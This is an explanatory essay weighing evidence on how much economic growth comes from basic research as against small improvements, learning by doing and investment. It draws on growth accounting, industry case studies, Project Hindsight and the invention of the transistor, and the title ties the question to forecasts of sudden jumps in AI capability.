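# How much economic growth comes from basic research, and what that implies for a sudden jump in AI capability

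## Basic research, economic growth and how each is measured

Basic research is work that people do to gain knowledge without a particular application in mind. Few economists doubt that it contributes to economic growth, along with applied research and development, the small improvements that workers and managers make during production, the spread of known methods from leading firms to the rest, and investment in buildings, machines and software. They have long disagreed about how much growth comes from each source. They also disagree about whether growth from the other sources would run out if basic research stopped.

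Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have based a forecast on this dispute. They argue that most growth comes from many smaller sources rather than from basic research, so nobody should expect one breakthrough to make AI capability leap ahead. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, makes a related argument, but about research and development as a whole rather than basic research or single breakthroughs. It helps to know what the growth statistics count before judging either the claim about growth or the forecast.

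### What counts as basic research

The *Frascati Manual 2015*, a handbook for measuring research from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), provides the standard definitions. It defines research and development (R&D) as creative and systematic work that adds to the stock of knowledge or devises new applications of existing knowledge. Basic research aims to explain why things behave as they do, "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but for a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses research and practical experience, and adds some new knowledge, to make new or better products and processes.

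The table shows an OECD example of all three kinds of work on the same piece of chemistry, alongside the latest US spending estimates. The estimates come from *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, a 2026 release from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the US National Science Foundation.

| Kind of work | Example from polymer chemistry | US spending, 2024 (estimate) | Share of US R&D |
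| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic research | Studying a class of polymerisation reactions under various conditions | $145 billion | 14.6% |
| Applied research | Optimising one of those reactions to yield polymers with chosen properties | $180 billion | 18.2% |
| Experimental development | Scaling the process up from the laboratory and testing ways to make the polymer and products from it | $668 billion | 67.3% |

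The OECD counts an activity as R&D only if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and able to yield results that others can reuse or reproduce. This excludes routine changes to products, copying and reverse engineering, market research, and tooling up a factory. A crew that finds a way to cut ten minutes from a machine changeover is usually not doing R&D by this standard, and neither is a firm that adopts a rival's method. So when economists compare research with everything else, "everything else" includes much of what people ordinarily call innovation.

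### Who pays for it and who does it

Total US spending on R&D was $937 billion in 2023, and NCSES estimates $993 billion for 2024. That is 3.4% of gross domestic product (GDP), which puts basic research at about 0.5% of GDP. Basic research's share of R&D rose from 9% in 1953 to a high of nearly 19% in 2010, then fell to 15% in 2023.

Businesses funded 75% of all R&D in 2024 and performed 77% of it. But the federal government was the largest funder of basic research, at 40%, followed by business at 34%, according to NCSES. In 2000 those shares were 58% and 19%, so the familiar picture of the government funding basic research and companies later exploiting it is less accurate than it once was. Universities and colleges performed 48% of basic research in 2024, and businesses performed 32%. Still, only 6% of business R&D in 2023 was basic research, compared with 63% of academic R&D in the 2024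 fiscal year.

These figures are approximate because they come from surveys in which companies, universities and agencies sort their own spending into the three categories. NCSES changed some of the questionnaires before 2010 to help respondents classify their work more accurately, and it cautions that small percentage changes in the historical data may mean nothing. In the 2023 survey, some companies removed spending that did not meet the definition of R&D, which NCSES says meaningfully lowered the total.

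### Why the border is blurred

The OECD distinguishes between kinds of research mainly by the expected use of the results. The classification depends on what researchers intend at the outset, regardless of what the work produces, so "basic" does not mean "important" or "revolutionary". Research with no application in view may lead to a new industry, but breakthroughs can also come from applied work, even when its commercial aim is narrow.

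Intentions can also be mixed. The OECD has a category for "oriented" basic research, which researchers expect to help with recognised present or future problems. Research on energy-saving technologies may qualify as basic if it has no specific use in view, even though everyone involved hopes to save energy. The search for a treatment during an epidemic may involve both basic and applied research, because the team wants to understand the disease and cure it. The same staff in the same unit often do basic research, applied research and experimental development.

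The three kinds also don't come in a fixed order. Experimental development can inform basic research, and basic research can lead straight to a product. *Innovation Lightbulb*, Heng's note for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives an example of the traditional order, from basic research to application. The gene-editing technology CRISPR grew out of research on a gene in the bacterium *E. coli* that initially had no immediate application. But it takes years of applied work to get from that research to a working treatment, and there is no natural way to divide the eventual benefit among the contributors.

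### How economists divide up growth

Economists usually start with labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. It can rise because workers have more capital, such as machines, buildings and software, for each hour they work (capital deepening), or because they become more skilled. The rest of the rise is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that measured capital and labour do not explain.

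Growth accounting is the arithmetic that splits a growth rate into these parts. In its basic form:

growth of output = growth of TFP + α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour input

The weight α is capital's share of national income. The reasoning behind it is that if competitive firms pay for each input what an extra unit of it adds to output, then an input's share of income shows how strongly output responds to it. Labour input here means hours worked, adjusted for the make-up of the workforce. Subtracting the growth of hours from both sides gives the version for labour productivity:

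growth of output per hour = growth of TFP + α × (growth of capital − growth of hours) + (1 − α) × growth of labour composition

The middle term is the contribution of capital deepening. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses "labour composition" to cover shifts in the age, education and gender of the workforce.

Using BLS data for 1988 to 2022, Epoch AI reports that labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year and TFP by about 0.8%. It attributes around half of labour productivity growth, or roughly 0.95 percentage points a year, to capital deepening. TFP accounts for another 0.8 points, which leaves about 0.15 points for labour composition. Over 34 years, growth of 1.9% a year raises output per hour by about 90%, while TFP growth alone would have raised it by about 31%.

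BLS's *Productivity, output, and inputs* gives the figures needed for this breakdown over almost the same period, 1987 to 2024. Output in US private nonfarm business grew by 2.9% a year and hours by 0.9%, so output per hour grew by 2.0%. Capital grew by 3.4%, labour input by 1.4%, and the two combined by 2.1%, which implies an α of about 0.35. Capital deepening therefore contributed 0.35 × (3.4 − 0.9), or about 0.9 points. Labour composition grew by 0.5% and contributed 0.65 × 0.5, or about 0.3 points. TFP accounted for the remaining 0.8 points. On these rounded figures, capital deepening accounts for about 44% of the growth in output per hour, a little less than Epoch AI's figure of half.

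### Solow's residual

The economist Robert Solow gave this method its standard form. His 1957 paper, *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function*, applied it to the United States from 1909 to 1949, when output per hour roughly doubled. Growth in capital per hour accounted for only about one eighth of the increase. Economists call the part left over, here about seven eighths, the Solow residual, which is the same quantity as TFP growth.

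Solow called the residual "technical change", but he warned that the term covered any shift in the relation between inputs and output, including the effect of better-educated workers. The residual therefore captures more than the results of research. Its size also depends on which inputs are measured separately. BLS separates out changes in labour composition. If it did not, the residual for 1987 to 2024 would be about 1.1 percentage points a year instead of 0.8.

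TFP still reflects a mixture of causes. *Eleven Facts about Innovation and Patents* (Shambaugh, Nunn and Portman, 2017) compares Argentina and Austria, which had roughly the same labour and capital per person in 2014. Austria's income per person was more than double Argentina's because its TFP was higher. Basic research probably doesn't explain most of this difference, because scientists usually publish their results and Argentine firms can read the same journals as Austrian ones. Shambaugh and colleagues point to institutions, policy, and how well firms use technology and better business practices.

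TFP growth does not closely follow research spending over time. BLS estimates that TFP grew 1.3% a year from 2000 to 2007 and 0.6% a year from 2007 to 2019. US spending on basic research rose by about three quarters after inflation between 2000 and 2019, according to NCSES. This is only weak evidence against the importance of research, since discoveries take years to reach production and American firms also use foreign ones. But it does mean that the contribution of research can't be inferred from TFP growth alone.

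TFP includes a good deal that is not research, but it also omits some of what research contributes. Since 2008 the international rules for national accounts have treated R&D spending as investment, which builds up a stock of capital as spending on machinery does. Part of research's contribution can therefore be counted under capital. BLS publishes a series for the contribution of R&D intensity to labour productivity, which was 0.3 points in 2024 (*Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series, from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis). BLS separately estimates spillovers, the benefits to firms other than those that paid for the research, in its *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector* tables.

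### Share, loss and return

The growth that comes from basic research can mean any of three numbers: the share of past growth that basic research accounts for, the growth that would disappear without it, or the gain from spending one more dollar on it. People often confuse them. For example, *Federal Investment in Science* (2026), a leaflet from the Association of American Universities, which lobbies for research funding, puts a claim that federally funded research accounts for 25% of business productivity growth since the Second World War beside a claim that R&D returns $5 for every $1 invested. The 25% is a share attributed to federal research of every kind, while the $5 is a return on R&D in general. Neither figure isolates basic research or estimates how much growth would disappear without the funding.

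The share of growth attributed to basic research depends on accounting choices about what counts as basic research and how much of the residual to assign to it. Epoch AI's figures are shares of this kind.

The loss depends on what would have happened otherwise, and it can be far larger than the share. Heng traces satellite navigation back to research on atomic clocks and hydrogen. When a delivery company fits its vans with receivers and saves fuel, a growth accountant counts the receivers as capital deepening and the fuel saving as TFP, and attributes nothing to physics. But satellite navigation needs both the clocks and the rockets that launch the satellites. If two inputs are each indispensable, removing either one loses the whole gain, so losses calculated this way can add up to more than 100% of the gain. The loss can also be smaller than the share. If another laboratory would have made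 the same discovery five years later, removing the first laboratory loses only five years of benefit.

Capital deepening raises the same difficulty for the whole economy. Shambaugh and colleagues write that without technological progress, there is a limit to how far extra labour and capital can raise income per person. In Solow's standard growth model, capital and output grow at the same rate in the long run, and labour productivity grows at the rate of TFP growth divided by (1 − α). With the figures above, that is 0.8 / 0.65, or about 1.2 points a year. TFP contributes 0.8 points in growth accounting, but in this model labour productivity growth would eventually fall by 1.2 points if TFP stopped growing, because firms would run out of reasons to add capital per worker.

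The return on an extra dollar of basic research is a separate measure from the share of growth that research accounts for, and it can be high even when the share is small. Suppose, purely for illustration, that basic research accounted for a tenth of US labour productivity growth, or 0.2 percentage points a year. In an economy of roughly $29 trillion, that is about $58 billion of additional annual output, which persists in later years. Divided by the $145 billion spent on basic research, it would come to about 40 cents of output a year per dollar for as long as the knowledge stayed useful. That would be an excellent investment, even though nine tenths of growth came from elsewhere. But the 40 cents would be an average over all the dollars spent. The next dollar might go to a weaker project, or duplicate work under way in another laboratory, and earn much less.

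## The view that most growth comes from small improvements, practice and investment

In *The Myth Of Creativity* (2006), a column for Business Week, the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson wrote that growth depends mostly on the "millions of small changes" that people keep making to everyday procedures. They think of these changes while doing their ordinary work. Hanson argues that organisations already have far more suggestions than they can try, but lack a good way to pick out the best ones and get them to someone who can act on them.

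Hanson accepts that some innovations, such as steam engines and mobile phones, are large. But he says they are rare and that several people tend to invent them independently, so the world would lose little if it had one fewer visionary. Independent invention shows at most that no particular inventor is essential, and growth could still depend heavily on inventions like the steam engine.

Hanson gives no data in the column, so the evidence for small changes has to come from other people's measurements. He also doesn't think that small changes rule out a sudden acceleration. In an earlier version, *Reality and Fantasy in Economic Revolutions*, published in Cato Unbound, he suggested that smart machines could make the economy double every week or two.

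### Whether technology comes from science

Hanson's claim is mostly about the size of innovations. The economist William Niskanen, the biochemist Terence Kealey and the journalist Matt Ridley write about where innovations come from, and argue that most new technology owes little to science.

In 1997, Niskanen, who had served on President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, argued against what he called "Bacon's chain", after the philosopher Francis Bacon. The chain links three claims, that basic research needs government money, that advanced technology needs basic research, and that advanced technology accounts for a large part of growth. A writer who once worked under Niskanen summarised his argument in an article for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University.

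Niskanen objected to the last link because the Solow residual covers more than technology. The Hoover article gives freer trade as an example, citing a 2019 review in which the economist Douglas Irwin found that growth was roughly 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points higher than a benchmark after countries reduced their trade barriers.

For the middle link, Niskanen relied partly on a survey by the economist Edwin Mansfield, published in 1991, of 76 firms in seven manufacturing industries. Mansfield found that the firms could not have developed 11% of their new products and 9% of their new processes without substantial delay if there had been no academic research in the previous fifteen years. By Niskanen's account, these products and processes made up only 3% of sales and 1% of the savings from innovation. In *The Case against Public Science*, a 2013 essay for Cato Unbound, Kealey draws on the 1991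 paper and a second one from 1998 to give slightly higher figures for academic research's contribution, 5% of new sales and 2% of the savings from new processes.

These numbers are small whichever version is right, but they measure something narrower than the importance of basic research. Universities do only about half of US basic research, and some of their work is applied. More importantly, Mansfield asked only about academic research from the previous fifteen years. If a firm used the chemistry of 1950 to make a new plastic in 1985, the plastic would be counted as one that didn't need academic research.

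Kealey traces his view to Adam Smith. As Kealey reads *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith considered the "common workmen" who used machines the most important source of new machinery, followed by the firms that built it and, last, academics. Smith also thought that most advances in science itself happened outside universities.

Ridley also draws on this period in a 2015 essay for the Wall Street Journal, where he credited technological advances to "practical men who tinkered until they had better machines" and noted that steam engines came before thermodynamics. He is right about the order, since James Watt's improved engine was in commercial use by the 1770s and Sadi Carnot didn't publish his theory of how engines turn heat into work until 1824.

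But steam is one case, and later industries may differ. Ridley pointed out that the discovery of DNA's structure relied on X-ray crystallography, a technique from the wool industry. Steven Corneliussen, reviewing Ridley's essay in Physics Today (*Worth of basic science attacked as a mere "myth"*, 2015), replied that James Watson and Francis Crick still had to do basic research to find the structure, and asked whether anyone outside a university would soon have done it instead.

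Electronics is harder to classify. Funk's *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* (Issues in Science and Technology) examined 143 start-ups worth at least a billion dollars each. Only eight had patents that cited more than ten different scientific papers, and six of those were biotech or bio-electronics firms. Another 119 offered internet services, most of which became practical because chips, displays and connections kept getting better and cheaper.

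This fits the small-improvements view well, but Funk also writes that transistors, lasers and solar cells grew out of new explanations from basic research, and that electronics would have improved more slowly without further advances in science. Funk's citation counts are better evidence of what entrepreneurs read than of what their products depend on. A ride-hailing company, for example, has no reason to cite solid-state physics in its patents, even though its customers need phones that contain transistors.

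### Learning by doing

If science isn't the main source of growth, some other process has to keep raising output per hour. Economists have studied one candidate, learning by doing, since the 1930s. In *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes* (1936), the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright found that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. The usual formula for a learning curve is:

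cost of the nth unit = cost of the first unit × n^(−b)

Doubling n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, then 2^(−b) = 0.8, and b is about 0.32.

Suppose that a factory's first unit costs $100,000 and that it makes 100 units a year. The second unit costs $80,000, the fourth $64,000 and the eighth $51,200. The later years look like this:

| End of year | Units made so far | Cost of the latest unit | Fall over the year |
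| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | $22,700 | – |
| 2 | 200 | $18,200 | 20% |
| 3 | 300 | $15,900 | 12% |
| 5 | 500 | $13,500 | 7% |
| 10 | 1,000 | $10,800 | 3% |

The factory gains just as much from each doubling, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Costs fall at a steady rate only if cumulative output grows at a steady rate. With b at 0.32, 5% annual growth in cumulative output would cut costs by about 1.6% a year. Practice can therefore sustain growth in an expanding industry, but it contributes less and less in one that keeps making the same quantity of the same product.

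Kenneth Arrow built a theory of growth on this idea in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962). He measured experience by cumulative investment instead of cumulative output, because new machines give people new problems to solve. In his model, investment raises productivity because workers get more capital and firms learn how to make better capital. Growth accounting credits capital only according to its share of income, so it could understate what investment contributes if Arrow was right.

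Arrow also cited the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per hour rose by close to 2% a year for fifteen years without new investment. That is about as fast as US labour productivity has grown since 1987. Horndal is only one plant, though, and economists remember it because the result was so striking.

Learning curves are also weaker evidence than they look, because they only show a correlation between cumulative output and cost. As a factory's output accumulates, its costs may also fall because its engineers do formal R&D, the plant gets larger, or suppliers improve their materials. Lower costs can also raise output, since a cheaper product sells more. In an industry with a 20% learning rate, practice may therefore explain only part of the 20% fall in cost with each doubling of cumulative output.

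### Improvement by users and the spread of known methods

Smith's workmen improved the machines they used, and users still do this. A user runs into a problem that the manufacturer doesn't know about, makes a change to solve it, and benefits immediately. If other users have the same problem, the manufacturer may later copy the change and sell it to everyone.

In 2000, Morrison, Roberts and von Hippel reported that 26% of 102 Australian libraries with computerised catalogues had modified the system far beyond the adjustments the manufacturer provided for. One library with books in several buildings added instructions for finding them. Surveys of other products, from surgical equipment to mountain bikes, give figures between about 10% and 40%. The rates for ordinary users are probably lower, because people who have modified a product are more likely to answer a questionnaire about it, and the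 researchers chose groups who cared a lot about their equipment.

Growth can also come from firms that adopt methods other firms already use. Suppose half the workers in an industry produce 100 units an hour each and the other half, in less efficient firms, produce 60, so the average is 80. If the lagging firms close half the gap over ten years, the average rises to 90, which is growth of about 1.2% a year without any new ideas. But closing the rest of the gap would add only another 11%, after which growth from this source would stop until the leading firms moved ahead again.

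Catching up takes time because copying is difficult. In Cato Unbound, Kealey cites Mansfield's study of 48 products that companies had copied in the 1970s. On average, copying cost 65% as much as the original invention and took 70% as long. Kealey attributes this to tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that people can't write down. When Harry Collins studied the spread of a new type of laser in 1971, he found nobody who had built one from written sources alone. The scientists who succeeded had all visited a laboratory with a working laser.

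Firms can get around this by trading what they know. Kealey and Ricketts (2020), in *Innovative Economic Growth*, cite a survey of eleven US steel companies, ten of which regularly exchanged proprietary information with other firms. In their example, if ten people each produce one idea and share it, each of them can choose from 120 combinations of three ideas, or 252 of five. Most combinations will probably be useless, but someone who shares nothing and learns nothing has only their own idea and can't combine it with any others.

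### Rayon plants and oil refineries

These mechanisms are plausible, but it is hard to tell how much they matter without studying particular factories. For *The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (1965), the chemical company DuPont gave Samuel Hollander unusual access to information about several of its rayon plants. He could use detailed cost records and much of the investment data covering thirty years, and could question staff who knew the plants. Hollander found that about 80% of the reductions in the unit cost of making rayon came from the cumulative effect of minor technical changes.

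Researchers have found similar patterns elsewhere. Knight, who measured the performance of early general-purpose computers, concluded in 1963 that their advances came from many small improvements by equipment designers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted more than 600 changes to one tractor model within two years, although a count doesn't show how much the changes were worth.

Hollander's 80% is strong evidence about rayon costs, but it covers one company's progress in making a product it already had. DuPont introduced nylon in 1939, after research by its chemist Wallace Carothers, and a study of rayon costs would leave out the value of nylon. Minor changes can also come from outside the factory floor. Knight's equipment designers were professional engineers, and some of their work would count as R&D.

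Oil refiners use cracking to split large hydrocarbon molecules into smaller ones that make good petrol. In *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, John Enos (1962) identified nine successful cracking processes introduced between 1913 and 1950, and traced each to the one or two inventions that first revealed the idea. The median gap between invention and first commercial use was 11 years.

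Enos then divided technical progress into an alpha phase, from the invention to the first commercial plant, and a beta phase of later improvement, which can come from building larger units, adopting advances from other industries, or gaining operating skill. In the 1920s refiners put more effort into improving and enlarging their existing processes than into developing new ones. Enos judged these improvements "as significant as the innovations themselves" by almost any measure except originality, though he still gave minor changes a smaller role than Hollander did.

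Enos's account also partly supports Hanson on independent invention. Joseph Adams, Jesse Dubbs and Carleton Ellis all had the idea of continuous cracking in about 1909, and four continuous processes came into use between 1920 and 1922. In 1936 the French inventor Eugene Houdry introduced the first practical cracking process that used a catalyst. A group of rival companies, led by Standard Oil of New Jersey, worked around his patents and had its own process, fluid catalytic cracking, in operation by 1942. But the rivals knew that Houdry's process worked, so this was as much fast imitation as independent invention.

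The main difficulty for the small-improvements view is that minor changes may depend on an earlier major one, which makes it hard to divide the credit. According to *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology*, fluid catalytic cracking was no more profitable than existing processes in 1942. Its great potential emerged only through fifty years of improvements, none of which equalled the original idea of a fluidised bed, in which the catalyst flows like a liquid. Judged by the gain at launch, that idea would get almost no credit. But without it, refiners would have had nothing to improve unless they had found another process that was just as good.

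Enos's history can't show whether improvements run out when no new major idea arrives. Each new process tended to replace the old one at once, so refiners stopped improving the old process before anyone found out how much further they could have taken it. The learning curve gives some reason to expect improvements to slow.

### Project Hindsight

In the 1960s, the US Department of Defense tried to trace a much wider range of technology to its sources. In Project Hindsight, teams of specialists examined 20 weapons systems and other military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. Each team compared a new system with an older one that did roughly the same job, and listed the science and technology that only the new one used. It then traced each item back to what the project called research or exploratory development events. An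 event began with a new idea and included the work that first tested it.

The teams had about three months for each system and found 710 events, according to the final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering. Of these events, 61% were aimed at the needs of a specific system. In *Project Hindsight* (1967), Sherwin and Isenson considered the most significant result to be that new systems outperformed those of 10 to 20 years earlier, or cost less, largely because of the combined effect of many innovations. Only 10% of those innovations existed when engineers designed the older system.

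The project separated directed basic research, done to solve an assigned problem, from undirected basic research, done to expand scientific knowledge. Undirected research more closely matches the OECD's definition of basic research, and the project gave it almost none of the credit. Kealey (2021), in *Don't Be like China*, reports that only two of the roughly 700 events (about 0.3%) were in pure science, and Niskanen used the same count.

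However, the method made a low figure likely. The teams looked only at work done after the Second World War, so they could go back only about 20 years. They found that directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapons system, but some undirected research took 20 years or more, so much of the undirected research that mattered to these systems may have been done before the period they studied. The comparison with an older system excluded still more research. For example, if two generations of missile relied on the same physics, that physics didn't count as an event.

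The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledged in the preface to the Hindsight report that the study "did not examine the role of basic science". It noted that basic researchers also contribute by educating the people who later invent and use technology, which a list of events would miss. TRACES, a study of civilian technologies designed to challenge Hindsight, gave undirected research a much larger role.

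Hindsight is still good evidence that weapons improved over a decade or two through many recent advances, most of them aimed at a practical goal. It is weaker evidence for the small changes to daily procedures that Hanson describes, because the teams counted only research and exploratory development. A machinist's faster way of assembling a torpedo wouldn't appear among the 710 events. The project's findings favour directed over undirected research, but they can't show how much either contributed compared with practice on the factory floor.

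### Whether governments should fund science

Kealey, Ridley and Niskanen all argue that the case for government funding of science is weak. Kealey wants the US government to cut its science budget. He argues that public money draws the best scientists away from industry, which makes companies' own research less rewarding, so they do less of it. He supports this with estimates from the OECD, the Congressional Budget Office and the Bureau of Labor Statistics in which publicly funded R&D had little or no measurable effect on growth. Those estimates are about who pays for research, so they could be right even if most growth came from science.

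In Cato Unbound, Kealey writes that growth in the leading industrial countries has stayed at about 2% a year for nearly two centuries, and didn't change when the British and US governments began to fund science on a large scale. This doesn't show that growth could continue without science, because private companies and philanthropists were funding it long before then. It also doesn't settle whether government funding affects growth, which might have slowed without it.

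Science could be vital to growth and still need no subsidy if someone other than the government would pay for it. Much of Kealey's writing supports this view. He reports that companies spend about 7% of their R&D budgets on pure science, and that those that invest more in it make higher profits. With Ricketts, he describes research as a "contribution good" because only active researchers have the tacit knowledge to use other people's results, so a firm has to do some research of its own to benefit from the rest. But if companies find basic research this useful, it probably matters more to technology than the 2% and 5% that Kealey takes from Mansfield suggest.

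Even if basic research accounts for only a small share of growth, that wouldn't settle whether to fund it, since the return on the next dollar could still be high. Some useful research may earn a private company nothing. Kealey and Ricketts give the study of rare diseases as an area where markets will fail people, and they say their model doesn't mean governments should stay out of research.

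## The view that growth rests on science

Kealey, Ridley and Niskanen argued against a view that has shaped American research policy since the Second World War. Its best-known statement comes from Vannevar Bush, an engineer who directed the US government's wartime research office. President Roosevelt asked him how the country could use the lessons of wartime research in peacetime. In *Science—the Endless Frontier*, Bush (1945) replied that new products and processes rest on new principles, which come from basic research. He called this research "scientific capital" and "the pacemaker of technological progress".

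In Bush's account, basic research provides general knowledge of nature, and applied research uses it to find complete answers to practical problems. Companies can then turn those answers into products. Later writers called this sequence the linear model. The political scientist Donald Stokes thought readers had made it stricter than Bush intended. He argued in *Completing the Bush Model* that Bush defined basic research by its search for general laws, but that readers focused on Bush's remark that scientists do it without thinking of practical ends, and came to treat basic and applied research as entirely separate. Bush also wrote that science helps a nation only "as a member of a team".

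Bush mainly argued that industrial progress "would eventually stagnate" if people neglected basic research for long enough. This is not a claim about basic research's share of past growth, so he could accept that most improvements in any one decade are small. For example, Bush credited the rayon industry to science, while Hollander traced most of the later savings in DuPont's rayon plants to minor technical changes. They could both be right, since DuPont needed a way to make rayon before it could reduce the cost.

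The United States is an awkward case for Bush's view, because it grew quickly in the nineteenth century while doing little basic research. Bush's answer was that American mechanics had built on European discoveries, and that the country could no longer rely on Europe for them. That is reasonable, but it means a country's growth may depend on research done in other countries rather than its own. Bush was writing twelve years before Solow's paper on growth accounting, and he supported his claim with examples rather than estimates.

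### Why companies may do too little basic research

Bush wanted the government to fund basic research partly because companies work under commercial pressure. In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), the economist Richard Nelson gave a more precise reason. A company compares a project's cost with what the company itself will earn from it. Suppose a $10 million study would lead to a discovery worth $50 million to the whole economy, but the company that paid for it would earn only $8 million because other firms would use the discovery too. The company would lose $2 million, so it doesn't do the study, and society misses a net gain of $40 million.

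Nelson thought this problem was worst for basic research. A company that develops a better pump can patent and sell it, but a study of how fluids behave might help the makers of aircraft, pipelines or artificial hearts, and nobody knows in advance which. A firm that makes only pipelines would gain nothing from the other uses. Nelson expected companies with many product lines to do more basic research, because they have a better chance of using whatever they find.

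Kenneth Arrow made a related argument in 1962. One person's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it, so once the idea exists, society gains most if anyone can use it for free. But then whoever paid for it earns little and has less reason to pay for another. *Public Funding of Universities* (Toivanen, 2026) gives CRISPR as an example of how quickly knowledge spreads. Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna published their gene-editing method in 2012, and by January 2026 a Google Scholar search for it returned about 400,000 publications.

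Patents could solve part of the problem by letting companies keep more of the benefit. Nelson assumed in 1959 that nobody could patent a finding about nature. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (Nelson 2006), he admitted that he had been wrong, because inventors had obtained patents on purified proteins and isolated genes. (The US Supreme Court ruled against patents on isolated natural genes in 2013.) He still opposed patents on science, arguing that technology advances fastest when many people try competing approaches, and that the owner of a patent on the underlying science can shut others out.

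Kealey and Ricketts would reply that companies have to do their own research to understand other people's, so they will fund some basic research anyway. Toivanen starts from almost the same observation but argues that the government of even a small country should pay for university research, because only active researchers can teach students to use the latest science. Businesses fund about a third of US basic research, which fits both accounts because it doesn't show whether they fund enough.

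Nelson's argument is about the return on additional research. The claim that growth would stop without science needs separate evidence.

### Knowing how and knowing why

The economic historian Joel Mokyr has tried to provide it, and received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for his work. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences summarises his theory in *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025). Income per person in Britain and Sweden hardly grew between the early fourteenth and early eighteenth centuries, despite inventions such as the printing press. Over the past 200 years it has grown by about 1.5% a year, enough to multiply income roughly twentyfold.

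Mokyr explains the change by dividing useful knowledge into two kinds. Prescriptive knowledge is knowing how to do something, for example by following a recipe or a set of drawings. Propositional knowledge is knowing why it works. Before the Industrial Revolution, inventors mostly knew how to do things without knowing why they worked. People who don't know why a method works can't easily predict which changes will improve it, so they have to try one after another. They may spend years on something impossible, such as a perpetual motion machine, and they eventually run out of changes that are easy to find.

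Understanding why a method works lets inventors rule out hopeless ideas and see where else it might work. New techniques also give scientists better instruments and new puzzles, so scientific and practical knowledge each help people produce more of the other. Mokyr thinks this feedback kept growth going after 1800.

The steel industry is a good example. In 1856 Henry Bessemer announced that he could turn molten pig iron into steel by blowing air through it, which burned off the carbon. Companies bought licences and followed his instructions, but their steel came out brittle. Bessemer had happened to use iron with little phosphorus, and theirs contained more. In the late 1870s Sidney Gilchrist Thomas, a clerk who had studied chemistry at evening classes, and his cousin Percy Gilchrist, a chemist, solved the problem with a lime-based lining that absorbed the phosphorus. Steelmakers could then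 use large deposits of European ore that had been almost useless to them.

Mokyr's theory also offers an answer to Ridley's point that steam engines came before thermodynamics. They did, but they came after research on atmospheric pressure and vacuums. In Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, steam condensed inside a cylinder, leaving a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. Historians don't know how much of the research Newcomen had heard about, though.

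Mokyr doesn't claim that science started the Industrial Revolution. He wrote in 2005, in a passage Toivanen quotes, that many important early advances "owed little to science in a direct way". Econlib, an economics website, gives the example of James Hargreaves, who made the spinning jenny by tinkering with machinery. Mokyr and Ridley therefore disagree mainly about what kept growth going after the first few decades.

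Their disagreement is hard to settle because the change from stagnation to growth happened only once, and many other things changed at the same time. Mokyr himself gives some of the credit to Britain's skilled artisans and institutions that made it harder for established interests to block new machines. The other half of the 2025 prize went to Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt for a model in which growth comes from companies doing R&D to replace each other's products, with no separate role for basic science.

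Propositional knowledge is also broader than basic research. Thomas and Gilchrist were solving a practical problem, so the OECD would class their work as applied research or experimental development. They used chemistry that others had worked out earlier, some out of curiosity and some for industry. Mokyr gives a strong argument that sustained growth needs people to understand how things work, but a weaker one that they must gain this understanding without an application in mind.

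### From quantum physics to the transistor

The invention of the transistor illustrates how these kinds of work fit together. Nelson (1962), in *The Link Between Science and Invention*, reconstructed it from laboratory records, letters and conversations with scientists at Bell Telephone Laboratories. A transistor can use a small electrical signal to control a larger current. Vacuum tubes already did this, but they were bigger and needed more power.

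Transistors are made of semiconductors, materials such as germanium and silicon that conduct electricity less well than metals. By 1900 experimenters knew that some semiconductors let current through more easily in one direction than the other. Early radio makers used this property without knowing why it occurred. They later turned to vacuum tubes, largely, according to Nelson, because engineers understood tubes better and could see how to improve them, which is what Mokyr's theory would predict.

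| Period | Step | Kind of work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1920s to 1931 | Physicists develop quantum mechanics, and A. H. Wilson uses it to model a semiconductor | Basic research |
| 1930s to 1945 | Metallurgists and radar researchers learn to make very pure crystals and add measured impurities | Applied research and experimental development |
| 1945 to 1947 | A group at Bell studies semiconductors and tries to build an amplifier | Basic and applied research together |
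| Late 1947 | John Bardeen and Walter Brattain discover the effect behind the first transistor | Basic and applied research together |
| 1948 to 1949 | William Shockley develops a fuller theory and designs the junction transistor | Basic and applied research together |
| 1949 to 1951 | Bell's researchers find better ways to grow and purify crystals, and build a reliable junction transistor | Applied research and experimental development |
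| 1950s | Engineers develop circuits and production methods | Experimental development |
| 1950s onwards | Factories cut costs and defects as they make more transistors | Manufacturing practice |

Shockley's first design used an electric field to change how many electrons were free to carry current. The effect was about a thousandth of what he had calculated and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Bardeen suggested that the electrons were getting trapped at the surface. While testing this idea, he and Brattain placed two contacts close together on a germanium crystal. They noticed that connecting one circuit increased the current in the other, which meant they had found an amplifier, though it didn't work the way anyone had planned.

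Electrons can carry current in a semiconductor, and so can "holes", places where an electron is missing, which behave like positive charges. Every semiconductor contains both, but researchers had paid attention only to whichever was more common. The new device depended on the rarer kind. Once Shockley understood this, he worked out what Nelson described with the phrase "the theory was the invention": a better design, the junction transistor, which nobody had yet built.

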